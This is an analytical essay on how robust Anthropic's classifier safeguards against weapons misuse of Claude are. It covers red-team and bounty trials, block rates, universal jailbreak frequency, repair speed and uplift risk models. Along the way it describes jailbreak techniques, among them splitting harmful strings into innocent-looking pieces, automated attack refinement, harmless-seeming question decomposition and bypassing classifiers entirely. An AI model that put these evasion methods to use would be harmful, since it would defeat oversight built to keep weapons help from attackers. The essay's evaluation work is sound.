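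Two more routes begin with the theft of Claude's weights. The thief might run the model privately, or might release an unguarded copy that someone else uses to build a weapon. Anthropic relies on the Security Standard to prevent both. In 2025, Anthropic said theft would be very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", and in February 2026 it changed this to "the majority". It considers the release of an unguarded copy unlikely partly because the thief would have to make it widely available without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down.

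Anthropic excludes the most capable state hackers from the Security Standard because it expects Claude to add little to the harm they can do. That may be correct, but Claude could still greatly increase the abilities of a beginner who downloads a copy those hackers stole.

In the last route, the attacker asks questions that seem harmless and pieces the answers together, without needing a jailbreak or a theft. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to work because it designed the classifiers to prevent it, but that does not show that they do. Its pre-launch tests suggest that many questions near the boundary get through. The classifiers blocked 64.6 per cent of the items from WMDP, a public set of proxy questions about hazardous knowledge, and 72.3 per cent of those from the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic did not expect to block them all, because neither set includes the questions most directly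 related to its threat model.

A better reason to doubt that a beginner would succeed this way is that they would have to know which harmless questions to ask. People with expertise are more likely to know, so this route is more dangerous when they use it.

By February 2026, Anthropic's list had grown to eight routes. It redacted the description of the additional one.

### How much help does a beginner need?

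Anthropic assumes that a beginner trying to make a biological weapon needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. It argues that the process is complex and takes months, so people without expertise would probably need advice throughout. Anthropic developed its threat models with advice from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

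Much of the case for the safeguards depends on the assumption that attackers need continual help. If they do, a jailbreak that answers one question is of little use to them, and a repair interrupts the whole project. How long they need help matters as much as how many questions they have. Suppose a project takes 60 days and a public jailbreak is available on one day in ten. The attacker still has six days of access, enough to ask dozens of questions. The interruptions only hinder attackers who cannot ask everything at once because their later questions depend on how earlier steps turned out.

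Anthropic acknowledges that a beginner might instead use Claude to quickly draw up a detailed plan, then carry it out alone. It has no confident view of how likely this is, and "provisionally excluded" such threats from its main analysis.

Its own uplift trials give some grounds for concern, since two days with an unguarded model considerably improved participants' plans. But two days is long enough to ask many questions, and a better plan may not be enough to produce a weapon. A real attacker who later ran into critical errors like those in the Opus 4 plans would need more help.

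Mowshowitz raises a further objection in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that a single exchange could make a substantial difference to an attacker. He agrees that sustained help probably adds more risk than a single conversation, but he thinks of weapons development as a series of bottlenecks, and an attacker may be stuck at only one of them. He also rejects the argument that Claude's poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unhelpful, because the attacker may be missing a specific piece of knowledge rather than a strategy.

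His objection is weaker for the person CBRN-3 describes, who has a basic technical background and probably many gaps, than for someone with laboratory training who has failed repeatedly at one step. The trained person is neither a beginner nor a state programme, so neither weapons threshold describes them well. The red-teaming criterion also offers little protection against them, because it counts only information that attackers can "consistently elicit".

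Anthropic replies that the safeguards would still reduce the risk. The classifier guards are meant to block brief requests as well as long projects, and most jailbreaks make the answers worse. However, Anthropic concedes that it is "harder to be assured of our risk reduction in this case", and in February 2026 it again said its confidence would be lower. Worse answers are also less of an obstacle to someone who needs only one, because a jailbreak that makes most answers vague is still useful if that one is correct.

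### The stronger attacker for novel weapons

Anthropic assumes a far more capable attacker when the threat is novel chemical or biological weapons that could do much more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Its example is a moderately resourced team with expert support. In its non-binding recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says safeguards should be strong enough that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors would be unlikely to reliably jailbreak models". It adds that developers would probably need security roughly equivalent to SL4, the fourth of five levels on the research institute RAND's scale.

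A team like this can have both skills. Its scientists can divide a project into questions that look like ordinary research, and it can pay people to search for jailbreaks full-time. It also knows more, so it is less likely to need months of guidance.

In February 2026, Anthropic had not extended its classifier guards to all the ways such a team might use Claude. It judged the risk low because its models were not yet capable enough, and it worried that broader blocking would hold back beneficial research.

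By August, Anthropic was treating sophisticated attackers as a practical problem for Claude Fable 5, a newer model that can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that these attackers know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model answers instead, by about 85 per cent, but requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still went to the less capable model.

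Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. According to Mowshowitz, the company now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic may overlook other ways a model could help.

The risk also depends on the number of capable attackers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August estimate gives each one a 1 to 10 per cent chance of attempting a novel weapon, and each attempt a 1 to 10 per cent chance of success. If an attempt succeeds, the chance that someone uses the weapon, deliberately or not, is 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single attacker. Anthropic's overall range, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, is ten times higher at both ends, which suggests that Anthropic assumes about ten attackers.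 Mowshowitz thinks several of the probabilities are too low, especially for large states that expect to succeed and for accidental release. If AI also enables more groups to make a serious attempt, ten will be too low, and the risk will rise roughly in proportion to the number of attackers.

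## How much effort must the safeguards withstand?

Anthropic dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's 2023 minimum of many dozens of expert hours and has not replaced it, so the best guide to how much effort the safeguards can withstand is testers' measurements. These range from ten minutes to several thousand hours. Much of that variation comes from differences in who was attacking, which system they attacked and what they had to extract.

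### What testers count as a success

A red-team result depends on how much an answer must reveal before it counts as harmful. To set this level in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a scoring rubric. They collected answers from a helpful-only model and had a language model list the key details those answers shared, such as a temperature or a type of protocol. A grading model then counted how many of these appeared in a tester's answer. The answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many as the average helpful-only answer. If helpful-only answers contained eight of the details on average, four were enough.

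The rubric counts details, which is easier than judging whether someone could use them. Sharma and colleagues report that the most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through their length. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. The grader also could not reliably distinguish ordinary knowledge from information that would help an attacker, so its scores could be too high or too low.

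### The two human trials

Anthropic ran the first trial on a prototype of its classifier guards. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. They knew how the defences were built, and for most of the trial they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

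Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Their summary cautiously uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". They calibrated the estimate on participants' self-reported hours, so even the low end may be too high.

Participants submitted 113 reports. None contained passing answers to all ten questions, and nine contained passing answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report had more than five passing answers. The best participant reached six by combining several reports.

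One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a bug had let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier flagged the answer. The researchers therefore did not count it as a failure of the classifier. That distinction would not matter to a real attacker, and Anthropic later said that it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

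The bigger problem with this trial is that the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so hardly anyone would pay for it. Sharma and colleagues also built a practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks instead. It blocked 95 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers.

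The second trial was the public challenge on chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of the challenge's eight questions and that four of them answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

People could easily take 50 hours as the cost of a universal jailbreak, but it isn't quite that. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by the company that hosted the challenge, breaks down the four winning entries. One team used a universal jailbreak and another used a "borderline-universal" one. The other two got through with several separate jailbreaks. (HackerOne also gives 339 as the total number of participants, rather than the number who passed the first question.)

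The average also leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it understates how long a typical participant would need, and many might never succeed. But if one success is enough, because the person who succeeds can share what worked, the fastest time (about 33 hours) matters more than the average.

The winners' passing answers were less complete than an unguarded model's, with a total score across the eight questions about 69 per cent as high. This was probably in large part because people moved on as soon as they passed. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

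Neither trial tested the classifiers that guarded Claude Opus 4 at its launch. Anthropic warns that the deployed classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake), and that both changes could make them easier to beat. The challenge was also about chemical weapons, while the first deployed classifiers covered biological ones. Results can vary a lot between questions. In the first trial, only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

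### What a block rate adds

To connect the old results to the new classifiers, Anthropic tested both systems on attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had extracted at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1 per cent of them, and the version Anthropic planned to release blocked 98.3 per cent. The planned release also blocked every item from an internal trial in which people had planned a biological attack.

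This is decent evidence that the new classifiers were no worse than the old ones against known attacks, but much weaker evidence about how they hold up against persistent attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 1.7 per cent chance of getting through and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 40 attempts gets through is then 1 − 0.983⁴⁰, or about 50 per cent, and a person can make 40 attempts in an afternoon.

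Real attempts are not independent. If the classifier blocks a prompt, it will probably block the same prompt with a few words changed, so 40 similar attempts are much less likely to produce a success than 40 different ones. But attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts may be better. Anthropic's test set could not measure this improvement because it consisted of old attacks that nobody had adapted to the new system.

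Success on different questions is also linked, which matters most for a universal jailbreak. If each of eight questions had an independent 1.7 per cent chance of success, someone who tried each once would succeed on all eight about seven times in a quadrillion. People do succeed on all eight, because an attack that works on one question often works on the next, sometimes after a few hours of adjustment. An average block rate doesn't reflect this link. If one attack always works and a thousand others never do, the classifier has a block rate of 99.9 per cent, but the attacker can use the one that works on every question.

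### What 3,000 hours without a success can prove

Hours of failed red-teaming seem closer to what "persistent" means. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is e^(−3000λ). This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/3000. So 3,000 hours without a success gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, though the true rate could be far lower.

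That bound gives little reassurance against the attacker Anthropic has in mind, who has up to a year. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours. At one success per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e⁻², or 86 per cent. To show from testing hours alone that such an attacker has no more than a 5 per cent chance, testers would need about 117,000 hours without a success. No company is likely to pay for that much human testing, so a claim that attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed has to rest on other evidence as well, such as how quickly the company detects and repairs jailbreaks.

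The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. 3,000 hours spread over 183 active participants is about 16 hours each, and the central estimate of 4,720 hours is about 26 each. In the public challenge, every winner took at least 33 hours. If people spend most of their time learning how the defences behave, then 183 people working 16 hours each are a much weaker test than 15 people working 200 hours each, although the totals are about the same.

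The hours also varied in value, because the participants ranged from newcomers to experienced red-teamers. The rate changes over time too, falling when the developer closes a weakness and rising when attackers work out a new approach. Anthropic acknowledges that its results are limited because few people in early 2025 had any practice attacking models with classifier guards.

### The 2026 classifiers

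*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next generation of safeguards. The older classifiers judged the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers had learned to exploit that separation. In the new system, a probe that takes little compute monitors Claude's internal activity during every exchange. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier that reads the question and the answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 per cent, down from 23.7 per cent for the first generation.

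The researchers compared four designs, including two intermediate ones. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
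| Single classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None in the bounty programme |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None |

The 2025 result, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak, came from a prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic. The version of that design in the first row refused less than 0.1 per cent, and testers found four universal jailbreaks in it, at the half-detail level. Testers had also gained experience by then, so the looser settings may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 3,000-hour figure describes a system that Anthropic could not have sold, and 27 hours is closer to what a usable version of that design could withstand.

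The final version did better. It went through an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and testers found only one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. But a single vulnerability is too few for a confident comparison. If the final version were no stronger than the oldest design, and vulnerabilities turned up at random, testers would find an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. If it were only as strong as the two-stage version before it, that chance would be 48 per cent, so it may be no more robust than that version. Anthropic also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the model behind the guards between rounds. The large savings in computation are much better established than the last gain in robustness.

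Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme in which nobody succeeds therefore doesn't show that the best attackers would fail.

### The AI Security Institute's times

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, employs attackers of this kind. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares two unnamed systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first and more than seven hours for the second.

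That is a fortyfold increase, and it is probably the best independent evidence that safeguards have improved. But the two times measure different activities, because the expert found and applied an already public attack on the first system and had to invent one for the second. The seven hours also exclude the team's prior experience, which may help explain why the team needed so much less time than the 50 hours in Anthropic's challenge. AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

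Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, called attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) and said that his team was working on better ones. He reported that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. Times also varied by topic. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful topics, so a single figure for a model's safeguards means little unless the tester also names the topic.

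More recent results concern hacking rather than weapons. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds of tests on the next model. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

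These times don't predict how long weapons safeguards would hold. A company can block most requests about dangerous pathogens without affecting many customers, whereas security professionals legitimately need much of what a hacker would ask for. AISI's testers could also see things that real attackers can't, including the safety monitor's reasoning and live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. A real attacker would presumably need longer, though nobody has published an estimate of how much longer.

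### The price of a jailbreak

Effort can also be measured in money, and Anthropic's bounty gives a rough price. If earning the bounty took 50 hours, the original $26,000 would pay $520 an hour, and the later maximum of $45,000 would pay $900. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a help page for participants, gives a maximum of $35,000, which would pay $700 an hour.

These rates apply only to people who succeed and receive the full reward. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first trial, or about $20 an hour over 4,720 hours. In the public challenge, the four winning teams shared $55,000 and everyone else earned nothing. If each winning team spent 50 hours, they earned an average of $275 an hour.

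A motivated buyer may therefore not need to match $900 an hour. Someone who can expect $20 an hour from the bounty might prefer a steady wage, especially if the buyer hides what the work is for. At $100 an hour, $45,000 pays for 450 hours, nine times what the winners needed on average. A buyer who wants a finished jailbreak would have to outbid the bounty, so raising the top reward by $19,000 raises the buyer's price by a similar amount.

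The bounty is still worth having, since it gives skilled people a legal reason to look for jailbreaks and report them. But outsiders can't tell how well it works, because participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even the jailbreaks Anthropic has fixed.

### Whether human hours are still a useful unit

All of these figures rely on an hour of work meaning roughly the same thing for everyone, which automation has made much less true. In the test of Anthropic's final 2026 system, participants made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, an average of 114 an hour or one every 32 seconds, so at least some of them were probably running scripts. Professional teams automate more. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had refused them, until it complied.

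Developers now automate the search as well. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks for more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one high-end chip for 80 years, before it released GPT-5.6. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks in the first round of internal testing and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

AISI's experts nonetheless found universal jailbreaks for the same model, often within hours. Computing time is therefore a poor substitute for human time. A skilled person with good tools can find attacks that a very large automated search misses, and such tools may soon let unskilled people do what only experts could before. A figure such as "50 hours" is useful only if the tester also reports the person's skill, the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Old figures in human hours will also overstate the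 remaining protection as AI models get better at finding jailbreaks.

However, automation can expose real attackers, because thousands of blocked requests are easier to notice than a few, and a developer can suspend the accounts that send them. Testers usually don't face this risk. The number of attempts an attacker can make before being detected may be more informative than the number of hours they can keep working.

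### From hours to a risk estimate

To judge from a number of hours whether a model is safe to release, someone has to work out how many attackers that much effort would stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this and applies it to a hypothetical developer. Researchers from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the MATS research programme and AISI wrote the paper.

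The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots how many answers each person has obtained against the time they have spent. Separate tests measure how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red-teamers' totals. This gives an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

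The next step is to estimate the risk, R, with an "uplift model":

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Experts estimate these quantities, partly from tests of what the unguarded model can do. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the guarded model, and the difference is the risk that the model adds.

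In the calculation, safeguards slow attackers down. An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unguarded model needs r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the added delay. Risk falls to the extent that attackers run out of time or give up.

The shape of E(r) matters a great deal. Suppose a project would take 20 weeks of full-time work with an unguarded model. If the attacker spends 50 hours finding a universal jailbreak that works indefinitely, the project takes just over 21 weeks. Hardly anyone prepared to work for 20 weeks would be deterred by that. But if the developer closes each jailbreak after two weeks of use, and the attacker needs another 50 hours to find each new one, only 80 of every 130 working hours go to the project, which then takes about 33 weeks. Repair accounts for about nine-tenths of that delay.

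Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue after release. In their example, if the risk is on course to exceed a preset threshold, the developer commits to bringing it back down within a month, restricting access if necessary. They test whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak that the developer cannot fix. With their illustrative numbers, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

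Sharma and colleagues had earlier used a simpler model, which treated a weapons project as a series of steps. From their best red-teamer's results, they assumed that an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets a partial one. The chance of getting a detailed answer at every step of a 20-step project is then 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. They concluded that safeguards could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects, but they called the model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, which they would not be if the attacker had a universal jailbreak. The uplift model of Clymer and colleagues can represent a universal jailbreak, because E(r) stops rising once the attacker has found one.

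Clymer and colleagues' method assumes that attackers need at least two weeks and many requests, so it works poorly for threats where a few answers are enough. It covers only novices with less than $30,000, who could not outbid Anthropic's current top reward, whereas Anthropic assumes that attackers have funding and does not specify a limit. Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that a developer who chooses cautious values throughout may raise false alarms.

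Even so, the method would make Anthropic's judgement much easier to check. In May 2025, Anthropic published red-teaming hours and a forecast of how often jailbreaks would be available, but did not estimate how many attackers the extra effort would stop. An outsider who doubts that 50 hours is a "significant obstacle" has few specific estimates to dispute. With an uplift model, they could dispute the number of attackers, the time attackers would spend or the speed of repairs, and see how much each one changes the result.

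## Does one universal jailbreak defeat the standard?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in the company's safeguards. One method split harmful strings into innocent-looking pieces within a longer text. If a single universal jailbreak defeats the standard, Anthropic has failed it, and so has every other company whose models AISI has tested.

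Whether one is enough depends on what "robust" tolerates. There are at least four ways to read it, from strictest to loosest:

1. Existence: the safeguards fail if anyone finds a universal jailbreak, even a tester who reports it the same day.
2. Publicity: they fail if a highly effective universal jailbreak becomes public, however briefly.
3. Availability: they fail if the public has such jailbreaks for too much of the time.
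4. Misuse: they fail only if people actually use the model to cause harm at scale.

The existence reading is the easiest to apply, but a jailbreak that only a tester knows about doesn't help anybody build a weapon. The publicity reading better reflects what attackers can get, but it treats a leaked jailbreak that Anthropic fixes within an hour the same as one that keeps working for a year. The availability reading separates those cases, but someone has to decide how long is too long for a jailbreak to stay available. Under the misuse reading, a jailbreak doesn't matter until it leads to harm.

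### Which reading Anthropic uses

Anthropic uses the availability reading. In the May 2025 document where it argued that its safeguards met the standard, it also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available "1 day out of 5–10, or less". These claims are consistent only if a public jailbreak does not, on its own, count as failure.

A footnote to the forecast supports the same conclusion. If the output classifiers go down and Claude answers harmful questions as a result, Anthropic will treat the outage as "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period when universal jailbreaks are available. Grouping outages with jailbreaks makes more sense if Anthropic is adding up the time Claude is exposed than if it is asking whether anyone has found a jailbreak.

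The policy's remediation criterion also rules out the misuse reading, because it concerns an adversary's ability to cause a catastrophe. That ability increases as soon as a working jailbreak appears, whether or not anyone uses it to hurt people.

Anthropic planned for breaches from the start, and in October 2024 it reserved one of its four planned layers for jailbreaks that had already got through. If it could not patch one immediately, it would adjust the model's prompting as a stopgap. By February 2026, Anthropic was calling attacks that "work only briefly" less concerning, because an attacker relying on them would struggle to get useful guidance throughout a long project. The word "sustainably" in the standard Anthropic now recommends to the industry also fits the view that brief breaches matter less.

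### How the days add up

The share of time that Claude is exposed depends on how often a jailbreak becomes public and how long Anthropic takes to fix it. As a rough guide:

share of days exposed ≈ jailbreaks per year × days to fix each one ÷ 365

Suppose, for illustration, that ten highly effective jailbreaks become public each year and Anthropic fixes each one in five days. Attackers then have access on 50 days a year, or about one day in seven, which is within the forecast. If each fix takes three weeks instead, attackers have access on 210 days, more than half the year, and Anthropic misses its forecast badly even though the jailbreaks are no more numerous or effective.

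This formula assumes that no two jailbreaks are open at once. If they appear at random times, some will overlap, and the share becomes 1 − e^(−nd/365), where n is the number per year and d is the number of days to fix each. This correction lowers the first case from 14 per cent to 13 and the second from 58 per cent to 44, which is still more than twice the upper end of Anthropic's forecast.

One day in five is 73 days a year. Seven public jailbreaks would use up 70 of those days if each took ten days to fix, the slow end of Anthropic's estimate for routine fixes. A single fundamental weakness that took two months to fix would use up about 60. Anthropic did not say how many public jailbreaks it expected each year, but it must have assumed either that there would be few or that nearly all would be fixed quickly.

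The forecast leaves out jailbreaks that never become public. A group could use a private jailbreak for four months while the public total stays at zero. Attackers may not need a jailbreak at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had literally gone around them. Anthropic's footnote covers outages, but such a gap can stay open for a long time, as it did when contractors used Claude without biological classifiers for almost a year.

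### Thirteen days in a 90-day project

Even if the safeguards perform as forecast, attackers may have a lot of access. Access on one day in seven gives an attacker about 13 days in a 90-day project, enough to ask 60 questions at fewer than five a day.

Few attackers' projects would run from start to finish without a jailbreak being open, either. If ten jailbreaks a year appeared at random and each stayed open for five days, about 93 per cent of 90-day projects would overlap with at least one.

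The attacker can't choose when the access comes. Under the same assumptions, someone who gets stuck on a random day waits about 32 days on average for a usable jailbreak. Three such delays would add roughly three months, doubling the length of the project and giving the attacker more time to give up or get caught. These delays don't affect someone who can ask everything in the first five days, so the protection comes almost entirely from problems the attacker could not foresee.

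The share of days also doesn't show how long each jailbreak lasts. Ten jailbreaks that last five days each and one that lasts 50 days both come to one day in seven. Anthropic thinks attackers need guidance for "weeks if not months", and the single long jailbreak would give them seven weeks of it without a break. If that is right, the longest period of access matters at least as much as the total, but Anthropic's forecast covers only the total.

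### Do jailbreaks spoil the answers?

One of Anthropic's two main reasons for tolerating some access is that jailbreaks tend to make Claude's answers worse, so an attacker with a jailbreak still gets much less help than an unguarded model would give.

The most direct evidence is the 24-person trial in which novices with an expert's jailbreak did worse than those with a helpful-only model and no better than those with only the internet. Anthropic had predicted that the jailbreak group would do worse than the helpful-only group if the jailbreak failed to bring out key strategic and scientific details. Graders with extensive biosecurity experience scored the participants' plans against a prepared rubric.

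That gap is the stronger of the two results. In a trial this small, a statistical test can detect only a very large difference, and it detected this one, so the jailbreak probably made the model much less useful.

The trial is much weaker evidence on whether the jailbreak gave any help beyond the internet. With eight people in each group, a difference must be about 1.5 standard deviations or more for a standard test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The test would detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call large, less than a third of the time, so the trial could have missed substantial help from the jailbreak.

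The jailbreak group's poor performance may have come partly from an awkward tool, not only from poor answers. An attacker with better software would not have that problem. Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the tool to get answers about virology, but technical problems with both the model and the tool led it to give the group an extra day.

Later work by outside testers supports Anthropic's warning against generalising from this one jailbreak. CAISI and AISI built automated systems that gradually improve an attack, and Anthropic reports that they used one to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. An attacker could do the same, so a jailbreak that at first degrades the model's answers may be improved until it no longer does.

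Anthropic also risks counting the same protection twice. Its forecast covers only "highly effective" jailbreaks, which by definition preserve most of the model's abilities. Anthropic then claims a further reduction in risk because these jailbreaks will probably still degrade the answers somewhat. That reduction should be modest, because the forecast already excludes the jailbreaks that degrade answers badly. The novice trial doesn't support a larger one, since a jailbreak that leaves people no better off than they would be with the internet is not highly effective. The trial is a good reason to reject the existence reading, under which even that jailbreak would count as failure, but not a reason to accept a more effective jailbreak for one day in seven.

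### How quickly can Anthropic close a jailbreak?

Anthropic's other reason is speed. Its method comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng, Michael and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic. The developer starts with one or a few successful attacks. A language model writes many variations on them, a step called "jailbreak proliferation", and the developer trains a classifier on these variations and harmless prompts.

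Peng and colleagues tested this with six known jailbreak strategies on three models. Given one example of each strategy, their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. For altered attacks, such as those using a different cipher, the factor was just over 15. That is still a large reduction, but the difference suggests that attackers can regain some of their success by adapting a jailbreak after a fix.

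Retraining worked much better with the variations. Without them, attacks succeeded about 12 per cent of the time on average after retraining, compared with about 1.3 per cent when up to 1,000 variations per strategy were included.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from its first human red-teaming trial. It divided them by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half, and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. Splitting by date makes the test more realistic, because developers have to use old attacks to prepare for new ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to look for a way past the new one, as a persistent attacker would.

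The retraining also caused more harmless questions to be blocked. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thinks it can probably avoid this by adding harmless biology to the training data. If it could not, and every fix raised the rate by the same 3.6 percentage points, ten fixes would bring it above 50 per cent. In its later work on Fable 5, Anthropic says it takes "time and iteration" to tune classifiers to avoid both blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones. A company that wants to keep its customers has to do some of this tuning before releasing a fix.

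Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into production could take days. A five-day repair is therefore plausible for a jailbreak that retraining can fix. But Anthropic expects some attacks to need entirely different defences, and by February 2026 it had found that repairs were taking longer in practice than it had hoped.

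Anthropic can't do any of this until it knows about the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify successful jailbreaks by analysing the model's answers afterwards. Anthropic chose to de-emphasise this kind of monitoring, which left it more dependent on its bug bounty, red-teamers and threat intelligence. Peng and colleagues point out that this approach works best if most of the people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use similar methods to malicious attackers. Mowshowitz was struck that AISI seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even AISI is near the limit of what is possible. If he is right, attackers may be able to find jailbreaks that Anthropic's usual sources would miss.

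Peng and colleagues also use the word "robust" differently from Anthropic. They propose rapid response as an alternative because developers may be unable to make systems "robust to persistent jailbreaking attempts". Six months later, Anthropic used the same method as part of its argument that it was robust to persistent attempts. The policy's wording partly supports Anthropic's usage, since it requires measures that "make us robust", and "us" can include the staff who repair the system as well as the classifiers. But someone who read only the phrase "robust to persistent attempts" would probably expect the safeguards to hold without needing repair.

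### One catastrophe or many small harms

Repairing safeguards after they fail is sensible when each failure does limited damage. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate on its own if a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. They say it works better when failures are "relatively low-stakes", because the developer can fix the problem before much harm accumulates.

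Most misuse of Claude is of the second kind. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including scams, influence operations and surveillance. In each case, Anthropic disrupted the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Victims of the first scams still lose their money, but Anthropic can prevent many later scams. For harms like these, the misuse reading is reasonable, and the number of incidents is a good guide to how well the safeguards work.

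A pandemic can do far more harm than a scam. Anthropic cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion compared with earlier forecasts. A scam that costs its victim $10,000 would have to succeed more than a billion times to do that much economic damage. If a company waited for catastrophic misuse before declaring its safeguards inadequate, most of the harm would already be unavoidable.

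A clean record is also weak evidence when the event is rare. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, ten years without an attack rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one every three years. Anthropic says it takes a preventive approach to novel weapons because rare catastrophes give little early warning and are hard to respond to iteratively. This is a good argument against the misuse reading for biological weapons in general.

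Chemical weapons fall in between. Anthropic thinks attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give others a chance to detect and stop them. Counting incidents is more useful in this case, though it means accepting that the first attacks will happen before there is any warning.

Attempts can give an earlier warning than completed attacks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) points out that requests can look harmless individually but not as a sequence over time. A developer may notice a long weapons project before it succeeds, but only if it keeps enough data to connect the requests and somebody looks for the pattern. This is another advantage of facing attackers who need sustained help.

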